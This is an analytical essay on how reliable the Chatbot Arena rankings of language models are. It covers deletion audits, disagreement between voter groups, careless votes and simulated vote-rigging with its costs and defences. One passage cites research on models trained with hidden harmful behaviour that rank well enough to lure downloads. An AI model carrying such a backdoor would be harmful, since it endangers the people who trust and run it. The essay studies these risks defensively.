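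If both groups fitted the same model to the same votes, the higher counts can't be minimums, because a refit confirmed the lower ones. The gap is widest on WebDev Arena, where Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179 deletions and Huang and colleagues needed only 18. The first search seems to have missed a much smaller set. Its 179 deletions also far exceed the 12 flips it needed, but that difference is possible without a miss if the flipped votes were wins by heavy favourites, which hardly matter when deleted. Anyone who uses these methods to certify a leaderboard as robust should expect similar misses.

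### Is this only a statistical tie?

If two models are too close to tell apart, we should expect a few votes to decide which one comes first. On this view, worst-case deletion provides no information beyond what a confidence interval already shows.

The objection is right for first place in the Arena data. Huang and colleagues also deleted a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the leader stayed first in 77 of the trials. Deleting a random 1% typically shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. The order reversed in 23 trials, so the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. When they deleted a random 0.1%, the leader stayed first 97% of the time, which implies nearly the same lead. With a lead that small, there is about a 53% chance that the first-place model was really the better of the two.

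In the other eight datasets, the leader survived every random deletion. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the rankings are stable when votes go missing at random. But the test is very easy to pass, because even a lead of a quarter of a standard error, which is a tie by any usual standard, would survive more than 99% of such trials.

The runs without close rivals are better evidence against the objection. After Huang and colleagues removed all votes involving one of the two tied GPT-4 previews, they had to delete 38 more to change first place. After they removed the models ranked second through fifth, they had to delete 63. They report these as 0.07% and 0.1% of the original 57,477 votes, but fewer votes remained in each run, so the true shares are somewhat higher.

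Those leads were probably much more than ties. In the full data, deleting two votes erased a lead of about 0.07 standard errors and deleting one did not, so each of the most influential votes moved the gap by very roughly 0.03 to 0.07 standard errors. If votes had similar weight in the smaller datasets, needing 38 deletions implies a lead of one to three standard errors, and needing 63 implies a lead of two to four. The second lead, at least, was probably significant, yet deleting about a tenth of a percent of the votes could still reverse it. The theory predicts that leads in large datasets can be both significant and this easy to reverse.

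Huang and colleagues also repeated the search with ranks based on bootstrap intervals, LMArena's rule at the time. In some arenas, one model held first place alone under that rule until they deleted a small fraction of the votes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the leader loses sole first place as soon as its interval touches a rival's. If the two intervals were barely separated, deleting a few votes can make them touch even if the rival doesn't overtake the leader.

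Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a much harder target. They took two neighbours in the ranking and required the lower one to overtake the higher one by enough that their 95% intervals no longer overlapped. For each dataset, they chose the pair that looked easiest to reverse in this way, usually well below first place.

| Data | Places | Deletions to reverse the order | Deletions to separate the intervals | Flips to separate the intervals |
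|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 22 and 23 | 2 | 19 | 12 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 31 and 32 | 1 | 31 | 17 |
| Vision Arena | 14 and 15 | 4 | 43 | 33 |
| WebDev Arena | 12 and 13 | 3 | 342 | 23 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 2 and 3 | 13 | 62 | 33 |
| NBA basketball | 8 and 9 | 2 | 46 | 25 |
| ATP tennis | 8 and 9 | 1 | None found | 7 |

Across all the changes tested, separating the intervals took about 13 times as many votes on average as reversing the order. On the Arena data, separating them still took only 19 deletions, or 0.03% of the votes. Someone who controls which votes count can therefore turn a near-tie into an apparently significant win for either model. The result doesn't show that a few votes can overturn a well-established lead, because these pairs began as near-ties.

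Arena chooses which votes to count. Its filters remove around 10% of submitted votes for very common prompts alone, thousands of times the share that decided first place in the audit. The filters don't target a particular model, so most of their effects should cancel, but they don't remove votes at random either. A stricter or looser filter could easily reorder close models, and the published interval wouldn't reflect that choice. Huang and colleagues also note that the bootstrap treats votes as independent draws from one population, even though the same person may cast several. Worst-case deletion doesn't need that assumption, but it doesn't show how likely a damaging deletion is.

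The search also can't show whether a decisive set of votes is abnormal. It picks the most influential of an enormous number of sets, so the set it picks will look extreme even in ordinary data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) provides a test for this in linear regression. The method splits the data into blocks, records the largest influence in each, and uses those maximums to estimate how large an influence chance alone would produce. In one illustration, a single point far from the others had a p-value of 0.04, so an influence that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. Neither leaderboard audit includes such a test, so the two upsets in the Arena data are evidence of a close contest but not of faulty votes.

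### Old votes and the current leaderboard

All these results come from old, partial releases. The MT-bench judgments date from 2023, the main Arena file from 2024, and the Vision, WebDev and Search Arena votes from no later than 2025. The main Arena file has 57,477 votes on 64 models, while Arena itself had more than nine million votes on 427 models in November 2026. The Waterloo study came out in 2026 but used the same files, and no audit of Arena's 2026 votes seems to have appeared.

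The theory gives a rough estimate of how many deletions would change the leader on the current board. In November the leader had about 4,300 votes and was 7 points ahead of the runner-up. Deleting one of its wins over a close rival would lower its score by about 0.08 points, so roughly 90 deletions would move it out of first place. That is 2% of the leader's votes and 0.001% of all votes on the board. The two models were also statistically tied, since the lead was a little over one standard error. Arena's weighting of battles would change the estimate somewhat, and a search through the individual votes might find a smaller set of deletions that is enough.

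## Voter studies: how disagreement between people changes the ranking

Suppose English-language voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and voters in other languages prefer it 35% of the time. If English speakers cast a share e of the votes, A's overall win rate is

0.60e + 0.35(1 − e) = 0.35 + 0.25e

A leads only if e is more than 60%.

| English share of votes | A's win rate | A's lead over B |
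|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | −17 points |
| 60% | 50.0% | 0 points |
| 70% | 52.5% | +17 points |

The voters' preferences are the same in every row. Raising the English share of votes from 60% to 70% changes the gap by 17 points, more than twice the top model's lead on Arena's November board. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, 57% of them on English prompts. At that share, B would lead by about 5 points.

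### How a model can beat every rival and still come second

Pooling can also produce an order that most voters reject. Suppose 60% of voters rank three models A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The head-to-head results are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

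A beats both B and C. Yet if every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, 53 points ahead of A. That lead implies B has a 58% chance of beating A, but B wins only 40% of their contests. If C is removed, the fit to the same voters' preferences puts A 70 points ahead of B.

This follows from the condition that each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. When all pairs meet equally often, a model with a higher score also has a higher expected average win rate. The scores must therefore rank the models in the same order as their actual average win rates, and B has the highest average because everyone prefers it to C.

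Ranking candidates by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. Here B gets an average of 1.4 points per voter, A gets 1.2 and C gets 0.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit always gives the Borda order if votes are unlimited and every pair is equally likely to be compared.

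The second condition matters because A would come first if A and B met each other more than twice as often as either met C. Arena weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pair meets, which cancels such differences and would put B back on top.

The ranking also depends on which models are included. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that duplicating a model can change a Bradley-Terry ranking. Adding a copy of C to the example would raise B's average win rate to 80% and leave A's at 60%, even though nobody's opinion of A or B had changed.

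Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects votes but is missing from the statistical model's data, such as who voted. They mainly studied reward models, but the same result applies to leaderboards. In one of their examples, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of the students who rate it come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers each high-income student's benefit by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 20. If 80% of the students are high-income, mentioning the grant raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but the answer that mentions it gets only 20% of the votes.

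A vote doesn't record how much the voter cares, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank alternatives by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. But if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every alternative, the model fitted to pooled votes does rank them by average benefit under mild conditions. The harm from pooling therefore depends on whether voters differ systematically.

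### Differences between languages

The boldest claim that disagreement between voters changes the ranking comes from Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. They used 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and 388 more to groups of votes that shared a language, a language family, a type of task, or some combination of these.

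When Moondra and colleagues ranked the models separately for each language family, each of the overall top five was, on average, 5 to 14 places away from its overall rank. Grok 4, which was third overall, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. But Grok 4 was released on 9 July 2025 and the votes end on 25 July, so it can't have had many votes in Arabic or Hausa.

Small groups are a problem for the whole analysis. Moondra and colleagues accepted any group with at least 50 votes, but ranking 52 models takes 51 free parameters. With so few votes, a fit can match nearly every result, whatever the voters think. The researchers also tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it. Language rankings predicted those votes much better than the overall ranking did, but some of that advantage would appear even if language had no effect. Random groups of votes did not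 show the same large gaps between models, which supports a real language effect only if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

Several of the other figures are also weaker evidence of disagreement than they look:

- **Votes that cancel out.** About 72% of decisive votes were offset by an opposite vote on the same pair (the paper's abstract says nearly two-thirds). That is what happens when pairs split 64–36, which they could do even if every group of voters had the same preferences.
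- **Five rankings that cover 96% of votes.** Moondra and colleagues count a vote as covered if at least one of five rankings gives the winner a high enough chance, and they infer that most users fall into five clusters. But five random rankings with large gaps between models would do about as well. Each has nearly an even chance of favouring the winner, so at least one of them does about 97% of the time.
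- **A top 50 that is almost tied.** They calculate that a 50-point gap, the distance from first to 50th place on Arena in May 2026, gives the leader only a 53% chance of winning. That calculation uses powers of e. On Arena's scale, which uses powers of 10, the chance is 57%, and about 190 direct votes would be enough to tell that from an even match.

Khalaf and colleagues avoided the smallest groups by keeping only the four most common languages in the same Arena release. They also kept only 23 models, which left 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. They then looked for pairs of models on which voters in different languages disagreed. For the five most contested pairs, they report "reversal rates" of 42% to 47%.

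These rates depend on which way each group leaned and how many votes it cast, not on how strongly it leaned. English voters leaned towards Claude Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the other three groups leaned the other way, though the Chinese lean was based on five votes. There were 54 English votes and 32 others, so two randomly chosen votes came from groups that leaned opposite ways 2 × (54/86) × (32/86) = 47% of the time.

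Chance alone would produce many pairs like this. If two models were equally good in every language, the three smaller groups would all lean the opposite way from English about one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so about 30 would show this pattern.

Khalaf and colleagues' test on held-out votes, which they had not used to choose models, is more convincing. They chose a mix of models to do as well as possible for the language group it served worst. On the held-out votes, that group was better off with the mix than with the single best model overall. Some of the difference between languages therefore seems to carry over to new votes, though a mix is also less exposed to noise than a single model.

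Even a real language effect may arise because a model writes worse Polish than English, rather than because voters have different tastes. Either way, the order changes with the share of Polish votes. But the cause matters to the model's developer, who could fix poor Polish but couldn't satisfy two groups that want opposite things.

### Differences by age, politics and region

Studies that record who the voters are can more easily separate differences between people from differences between languages. The largest is HUMAINE, run by Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the results, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner or called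 a tie, and compared the models on four narrower qualities. The researchers adjusted the results to match census data.

Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

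The method may explain part of the contrast between age and the other two traits. The statistical model pulls each group's scores towards the average, and the pull is stronger when a group has fewer votes. Votes were split among more political and ethnic groups than age groups, so the political and ethnic estimates may have stayed closer to the average. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate, so some of the changes in ranking are due to chance.

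First place was much more secure. Petrova and colleagues give Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, and it also came first on each of the four narrower qualities. It led Moondra and colleagues' overall ranking of Arena votes as well, even though Arena's voters are visitors who volunteer. But HUMAINE's runner-up, DeepSeek V3, was outside the top ten in the Arena data.

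The ranking also depends on what voters are asked to judge. Grok 3 came second when HUMAINE's participants judged reasoning and how well the model did the task, but eighth when they judged its communication style. When voters are asked only to pick the better answer, each voter decides how much each of these counts.

An earlier dataset, PRISM, covers more countries but far fewer people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The researchers asked for some ordinary conversations, some about personal values, and some about controversial subjects. They turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons and ranked the models with a method related to Google's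 PageRank.

Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among Americans. These are each model's largest moves, picked from many comparisons, and the regional groups were small. Kirk and colleagues also found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, with the top ten models close together.

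The subject of the conversation changed the ranking too. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in ordinary conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. This makes regional differences harder to interpret, because people from different places may ask about different things. In a few cases, though, people asked nearly the same question and still preferred different answers. One such question, asked by seven religious and seven non-religious participants, was whether God exists.

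Kirk and colleagues also report that no model had majority support. In the US sample, participants rated the most popular model highest 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because random choice among four answers would give each model 25%, so even a clear favourite could easily get less than half.

### Voters who change over time

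The same people can also judge differently a year later. Chen and colleagues tested this on Arena with pairs of models whose versions never changed. At the time, voters could choose one answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Across 14 pairs with enough votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

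The arrival of new voters can't explain all of this. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers, based on network addresses, for at least a month each, and found a rise of 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. Controlling for language, difficulty and type of prompt barely changed the overall result. The researchers suggest that people came to expect more as they got used to better models.

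Preferences between models were steadier. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Harsher voters can still change the scores. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and "both are bad" counts as a tie. If decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, its lead shrinks from about 83 points to 66, but the order stays the same.

The flat trend is reassuring for models that are far apart, but it is too imprecise to settle close contests. Chen and colleagues' 95% interval is consistent with a shift of up to 1.9 percentage points either way between January and mid-August 2024, or about 15 Elo points, which is twice the top model's lead in November. The estimate also averages over many pairs, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

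### Careless votes and honest disagreement

Some votes reflect no real preference at all. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Zhao, Rush and Goyal simulated apathetic voters by replacing some of the results in a public Arena file with random ones. The file covered 64 models, and they tracked three of them:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
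|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. Llama 2 13B fell two places at 5% but rose five at 10%, so chance differences between draws probably mattered more than the share of random votes.

Random votes don't favour any model. If 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 59%, and a 52% win rate becomes 51.8%. The gaps shrink, but the order usually stays the same if there are enough votes. In a close contest between two models, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones typically moves the gap by about 0.45 standard errors, which is less than ordinary sampling error. The five-place moves mostly show how close together the mid-table models were.

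Careless votes distort a ranking more when they lean the same way. Suppose 10% of voters always choose the longer answer, and A's answers are always longer than B's. If everyone else splits evenly, A gets 55% of the votes and leads by 35 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November.

The annotation company Surge AI claims that Arena voters skim answers for a couple of seconds and reward length, bold headings and emojis over accuracy. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

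Surge sells expert human annotation, so it gains if AI companies stop trusting free public votes. It also doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it treated ties. If all 500 had picked a winner, and Surge was always right, the voters would have chosen the better answer slightly less often than by chance. A ranking built from such votes would tend to put worse models above better ones. That is hard to believe, because Prolific's paid participants put the same model first as Arena's voters did. The cake pan example shows that some voters reward false answers, but the 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many do.

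A voter can also disagree with a reviewer without being careless. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, and they judged five separate qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed little even when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o.

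Four students are a small sample, but the result suggests that filtering out people who disagree with the majority would also remove careful voters with unusual preferences. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of models with other people's, because people tend to agree more about models than about individual answers. But most Arena users cast too few votes to produce a ranking. In Chen and colleagues' data, the average was about three votes per identifier.

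### The case for a broad crowd

Many critics of Arena still think a large public vote is worth having. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the platform, acknowledges that such sites gather large numbers of real prompts, adapt more easily than fixed tests, and carry less risk that models have seen the questions in training. Zhao and colleagues call open platforms "an invaluable resource" for researchers. On this view, a public vote is valuable because its voters are varied. A small panel might agree more, but only about the questions and qualities its organizers had in mind.

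PRISM offers some direct evidence for this. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly let a small group choose a model for everyone, then checked how well the choice suited the wider US or UK sample. Representative groups of 100 people generally chose better than groups of 10, 20 or 50. In the US, groups of 100 men chose worse for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100.

In one exception, groups of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the whole population than representative groups did, but worse for people who weren't white. The choice with the highest average can leave a minority worse off, as in the Pell Grant example.

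These results favour a representative crowd, but a large crowd isn't necessarily representative. People choose whether to visit Arena, and some vote far more than others. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes. Arena's overall ranking is therefore most useful to people whose languages, tasks and tastes resemble those of its regular voters. For anyone else, a large lead is still informative, but a lead of a few points could easily reverse among their own users.

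## Simulations of strategic voting

Disagreement among honest voters can change a ranking, but a strategic voter changes it deliberately by always voting for or against one target model. To do this, the voter must guess accurately which model wrote each anonymous answer and cast enough votes that the platform accepts.

Developers have an obvious motive to rig votes, and an advantage because they know their own models best. Outsiders can also profit. Mousterou (2025) noted that the betting site Polymarket was using Chatbot Arena for bets on which AI model would rank first at the end of January 2025. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models*, describe a more dangerous motive. They trained models with hidden harmful behaviour that still performed well enough to rank highly, and they warn that an attacker could use a high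 rank, helped by rigged votes, to get people to download such a model. Many people download models from little-known sources. In May 2025, one person's compressed copy of Microsoft's Phi 3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads, almost as many as the original's 316,000.

### Votes and interactions

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it would take to move a model up or down on Chatbot Arena. The lead author, Yangsibo Huang, is not the Huang who worked on the deletion audit. Arena's developers co-wrote the paper and supplied the simulation platform. The team worked offline with 1,670,250 past votes from 477,322 users, so no false votes reached the real leaderboard.

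The researchers first tried to identify models from their answers, and were over 95% accurate for most of the 22 models they tested. They then simulated an attacker who identified models correctly 95% of the time. The attacker voted for the target model whenever they thought they recognized it, and otherwise didn't vote. The researchers counted both votes and interactions, which include every prompt the attacker submitted, whether or not they voted. The table shows how many votes and interactions it took to lift each of four models to first place.

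| Model | Starting place | Existing votes | Votes added | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2 | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3 | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Each battle involves two of 129 models, so any one model appears in about one battle in 65, which is why 696 votes took 45,000 interactions.

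The vote counts are probably too low. The target appears so rarely that an attacker with a 5% error rate will be wrong most of the times they think they have found it. In 45,000 interactions, the target appears about 700 times, while the errors produce more than 2,000 false alarms. The reported 696 votes match the number of times the target actually appears, so they seem to leave out the mistaken votes. Those votes would be spread across other models and largely cancel out, but the attacker would still have to get them past the platform's filters.

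The number of strategic votes needed also depends on how many votes the target already has. By the influence formula, one added win over an equally strong opponent raises a model with n votes by about 347/n points. A model with 20,000 votes needs about 58 such wins to gain a point, and GPT-4o, with 77,509 votes, would need about 223.

Low-ranked models take fewer votes to move because they usually have fewer votes already. Lifting the last-placed model, LLaMA 13B, by four places took 381 votes, about an eighth of what Claude needed to climb from fifth to first. But LLaMA had only 2,443 votes, so those 381 equaled 16% of its existing total, compared with 7% for Claude.

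The number of votes needed to move a model also depends on the gaps between models. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write that moving a high-ranked model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their results this holds for only six of the eight one-place moves within the top five. The other two took 1,236 and 3,125 votes, and both crossed the gap between third and fourth place.

Arena now has more than five times as many votes as the simulation used, but a new model still starts with none. If the runner-up on the November 2026 board had about as few votes as the leader, roughly 100 added wins would close the gap, compared with 696 in the simulation. Both figures assume that the platform accepts every vote. The number of interactions is harder to estimate because Arena's policy allows it to show new and leading models more often.

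### Votes on other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes about 64 of every 65 interactions. Min and colleagues found that votes between other models can also change the target's ranking, so the attacker can use those interactions too.

Suppose three pairs of models have each split 100 votes evenly: the target T and X, T's rival R and Y, and X and Y. All four models have the same score. One more win for X over Y puts X 3.4 points above Y. Because T is still even with X, and R with Y, T is now also 3.4 points above R, although the new vote involved neither of them.

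This works because T and R have faced different opponents. If each had met X and Y equally often, the extra vote would not have changed the gap between T and R. On a leaderboard where most pairs meet often, a vote on other models therefore helps the target much less than a vote on the target itself, but an attacker can cast far more votes on other models.

Min and colleagues simulated both approaches on about 1.7 million past Arena votes covering 129 models. In the indirect approach, the attacker voted in every battle, choosing the result that most helped the target against the model one place above it. In the basic test, the attacker always knew which models had answered. The targets started at an average rank of about 92.

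| Interactions | Places gained, voting only on the target | Places gained, voting in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

Min and colleagues use "votes" for what Huang, Nasr and colleagues call interactions, which makes the two studies easy to misread when compared. In 20,000 interactions, the target appears about 310 times. Voting in every battle doubled the gain from voting only when the target appeared, but took about 65 times as many actual votes. Voting in every battle is more efficient if the platform mainly limits how many prompts people submit, but possibly less efficient if the main difficulty is getting each vote accepted.

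They also write that rigging "hundreds of" new votes is enough to improve a model's rank. That may be true for some models whose scores are close together, but the smallest number of rigged votes in their reported averages is 5,000, or about 1,000 votes per place gained.

The best evidence that indirect votes work is a test in which the attacker raised the target by five or six places, even though the target never appeared in a battle.

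Popular models were harder to move. When Min and colleagues repeated the basic test on the 22 models from the other study, voting in every battle raised them two places on average, while voting only on the target raised them about one. GPT-4o mini stayed fourth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth. Huang, Nasr and colleagues had estimated that raising Claude one place would take 18,000 interactions, close to the 20,000 that Min and colleagues used, so the two studies roughly agree about models near the top of the leaderboard.

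Voting in every battle also requires the attacker to recognize every model instead of just one. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the battles, the gain fell from ten places to between four and six. Min and colleagues then ran a more realistic test with imperfect recognition, 25 models and about 23,000 past votes. An attacker who had all the past votes gained about five places, and one who had only the public scores gained about three. Keeping the vote data secret would weaken the attack but not stop it. However, each new vote counted for much more in this test than it would on Arena, because the test had so few models and past votes.

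Oyarhoseini and colleagues made the indirect approach more efficient by using influence scores to choose the votes. Their program received one pair at a time and could skip it, pick either side as the winner, or call a tie. After each vote, it recalculated which rival the target had to pass. Moving a model into or out of a chosen top-k set took about 74 votes on average, compared with about 92 for Min and colleagues' method.

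These numbers are much too low to use as estimates for Arena. They average over seven datasets, including basketball and tennis, and the program knew the identity of every competitor. Each run also ended after 120 pairs, so a failed attempt could add at most 120 votes to the average. The comparison still suggests that an attacker could do better than the method in Min and colleagues' simulations.

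### Why adding votes costs more than deleting them

The audits needed two deletions to change first place in a file of Arena votes. An outsider trying to do the same on the full leaderboard faces a much higher cost:

| What the attacker can do | Changes needed | Votes in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Delete any vote | 2 votes | 57,477 |
| Add votes on any pair, with any winner | 9 votes | 57,477 |
| Add votes only when the target appears | 696 votes | 1,670,250 |
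| The same, counting every prompt | 45,000 interactions | 1,670,250 |

An outsider can't delete other people's votes, and a new win for the target usually has less influence than the two upsets the audit deleted.

The increase from 9 votes to 696 comes more from the data. The top two models in the smaller file were almost exactly tied, and each had far fewer votes than the leading models in the simulation. Random matchups further increase the number of votes needed. A win over the rival raises the target's rating and lowers the rival's, but most battles pair the target with some other model.

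The final increase, from 696 votes to 45,000 interactions, is the cost of waiting for the target to appear.

### What defences cost an attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues add up the cost of an attack as follows:

total cost = accounts × cost per account + actions × cost per action + cost of learning to recognize the target

With no defences, an attacker could cast every vote from one account, and the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for recognizing the target. Arena has always had some defences, so a real attack would have cost more.

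Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and a rate limit forces the attacker to get more accounts. An attack of 45,000 interactions would take 450 accounts if each could submit 100 prompts, or 4,500 if the limit were 10. Most honest voters would hardly notice even the stricter limit, since users in the data cast an average of 3.5 votes each. A login might still affect the ranking by discouraging some people from taking part or changing what they ask.

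Rejecting repeated prompts could make an attack far more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that preparing to recognize models' answers to a new prompt costs about $2.20. At that price, the 45,000 interactions would cost $99,000, and moving Claude from fifth to first would cost about $453,000. But these totals assume that the attacker must prepare again for every prompt. The recognition method that Min and colleagues used also worked on prompts it had not been trained on, so the real cost could be much lower.

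Arena can also look for voters whose choices don't resemble other people's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues designed a test that calculates how probable a person's voting record would be if they were an honest voter. It flags the record if fewer than 1% of simulated honest records are as improbable. The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but missed those whose other votes looked ordinary. The researchers could catch more of these attackers by publishing slightly inaccurate scores, because an attacker who relied on those scores would stand out. Adding more noise caught more attackers but made the public ranking less accurate.

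A 1% threshold also flags some honest people with unusual preferences, up to about 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the data.

Min and colleagues tried two simpler rules. One suspended voters who made the same choice many times in a row. Even when it allowed 100 identical choices before suspending a voter, it removed 80% of the gain made by an attacker who always abstained when the target was absent. The other rule discarded surprising results. When it threw out every loss by a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, an attacker who voted in every battle still gained six or seven places, compared with ten without the rule.

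Discarding upsets would also badly distort a ranking built from honest votes. If A beats B 75% of the time, throwing out B's wins makes it look as though A always wins, and the apparent gap between them would keep growing as new votes arrived.

None of these defences can stop an attacker with enough money. Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could hire many real people to vote, and they aim only to make an attack more expensive.

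### Have people tried it?

In January 2025, Arena's developers said in their paper with Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and the developers were adding login and further checks. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, doesn't mention any attempts, and Arena doesn't seem to have published a later statement on whether it has found any.

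At least one person has claimed online to have rigged the ranking and won thousands of dollars by betting on it. LMArena replied that its protections can filter out such votes without the voter noticing. Neither seems to have published evidence of whether the votes counted.

Betting has raised similar suspicions elsewhere. Castle's *will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a song that briefly topped a US Spotify chart while people were betting on it. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams it considered artificial, though nobody has publicly shown that they were connected to the bets. On Arena, a few hundred votes could be enough to change the leader. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because rigged votes that pass the filters look like ordinary ones.

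## The record of a working leaderboard: private tests, uneven sampling and removed models

A company can also improve its place on Arena without any false votes, by testing several versions of a model in private and publishing only the best one. Arena itself affects the ranking by deciding how often each model appears and when to retire it. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the main study of these practices, drew on about 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers. Arena published a point-by-point reply. Neither side is neutral, because Arena was defending its own product and most of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. The researchers began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones.

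To count the private tests from outside Arena, the researchers ran a script that started 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Arena discards votes from such conversations, and the script voted only for ties, so it should not have disturbed the ranking. On the main leaderboard, the researchers traced 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's appeared in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and it had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. They found no private models from academic labs.

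Models don't always identify themselves correctly. Some of Arena's own experimental systems called themselves ChatGPT, and four of the 27 Meta attributions rest on only one or two answers each. Still, Arena disputes several other figures in its reply but not the count of 27.

The researchers call private testing an unstated policy that favours a few companies. Arena answers that it published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow multiple variants, so a company that read the earlier rules could easily have missed the option.

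### What the best of several versions gains

Suppose a company submits N copies of the same model. Their true scores are equal, but their measured scores differ by chance. Against equally strong opponents, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If the company publishes only the highest score, its expected gain is

gain = e_N × 347/√n

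where e_N is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.25 for 50, so the best of 10 copies gains about 10 points and the best of 50 about 14. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for 50 copies because it replaces e_N with √(2 ln N), which is somewhat too high.

Arena's simulation produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties may explain why this is lower than the gain calculated without them. If 30% of votes are ties and each counts as half a win, the standard error falls to 5.3 points and the best of 50 copies gains about 12 points.

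The two sides nearly agree about identical models, but they disagree about the much larger gains that the researchers reported from their own simulation. The researchers' summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20. Chance alone can't produce either gain after 3,000 votes, so the variants' true scores must differ. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires true scores with a standard deviation of about 26 points, and a 100-point gain from ten requires about 65. For comparison, first and tenth place on Arena's November board were 26 points apart.

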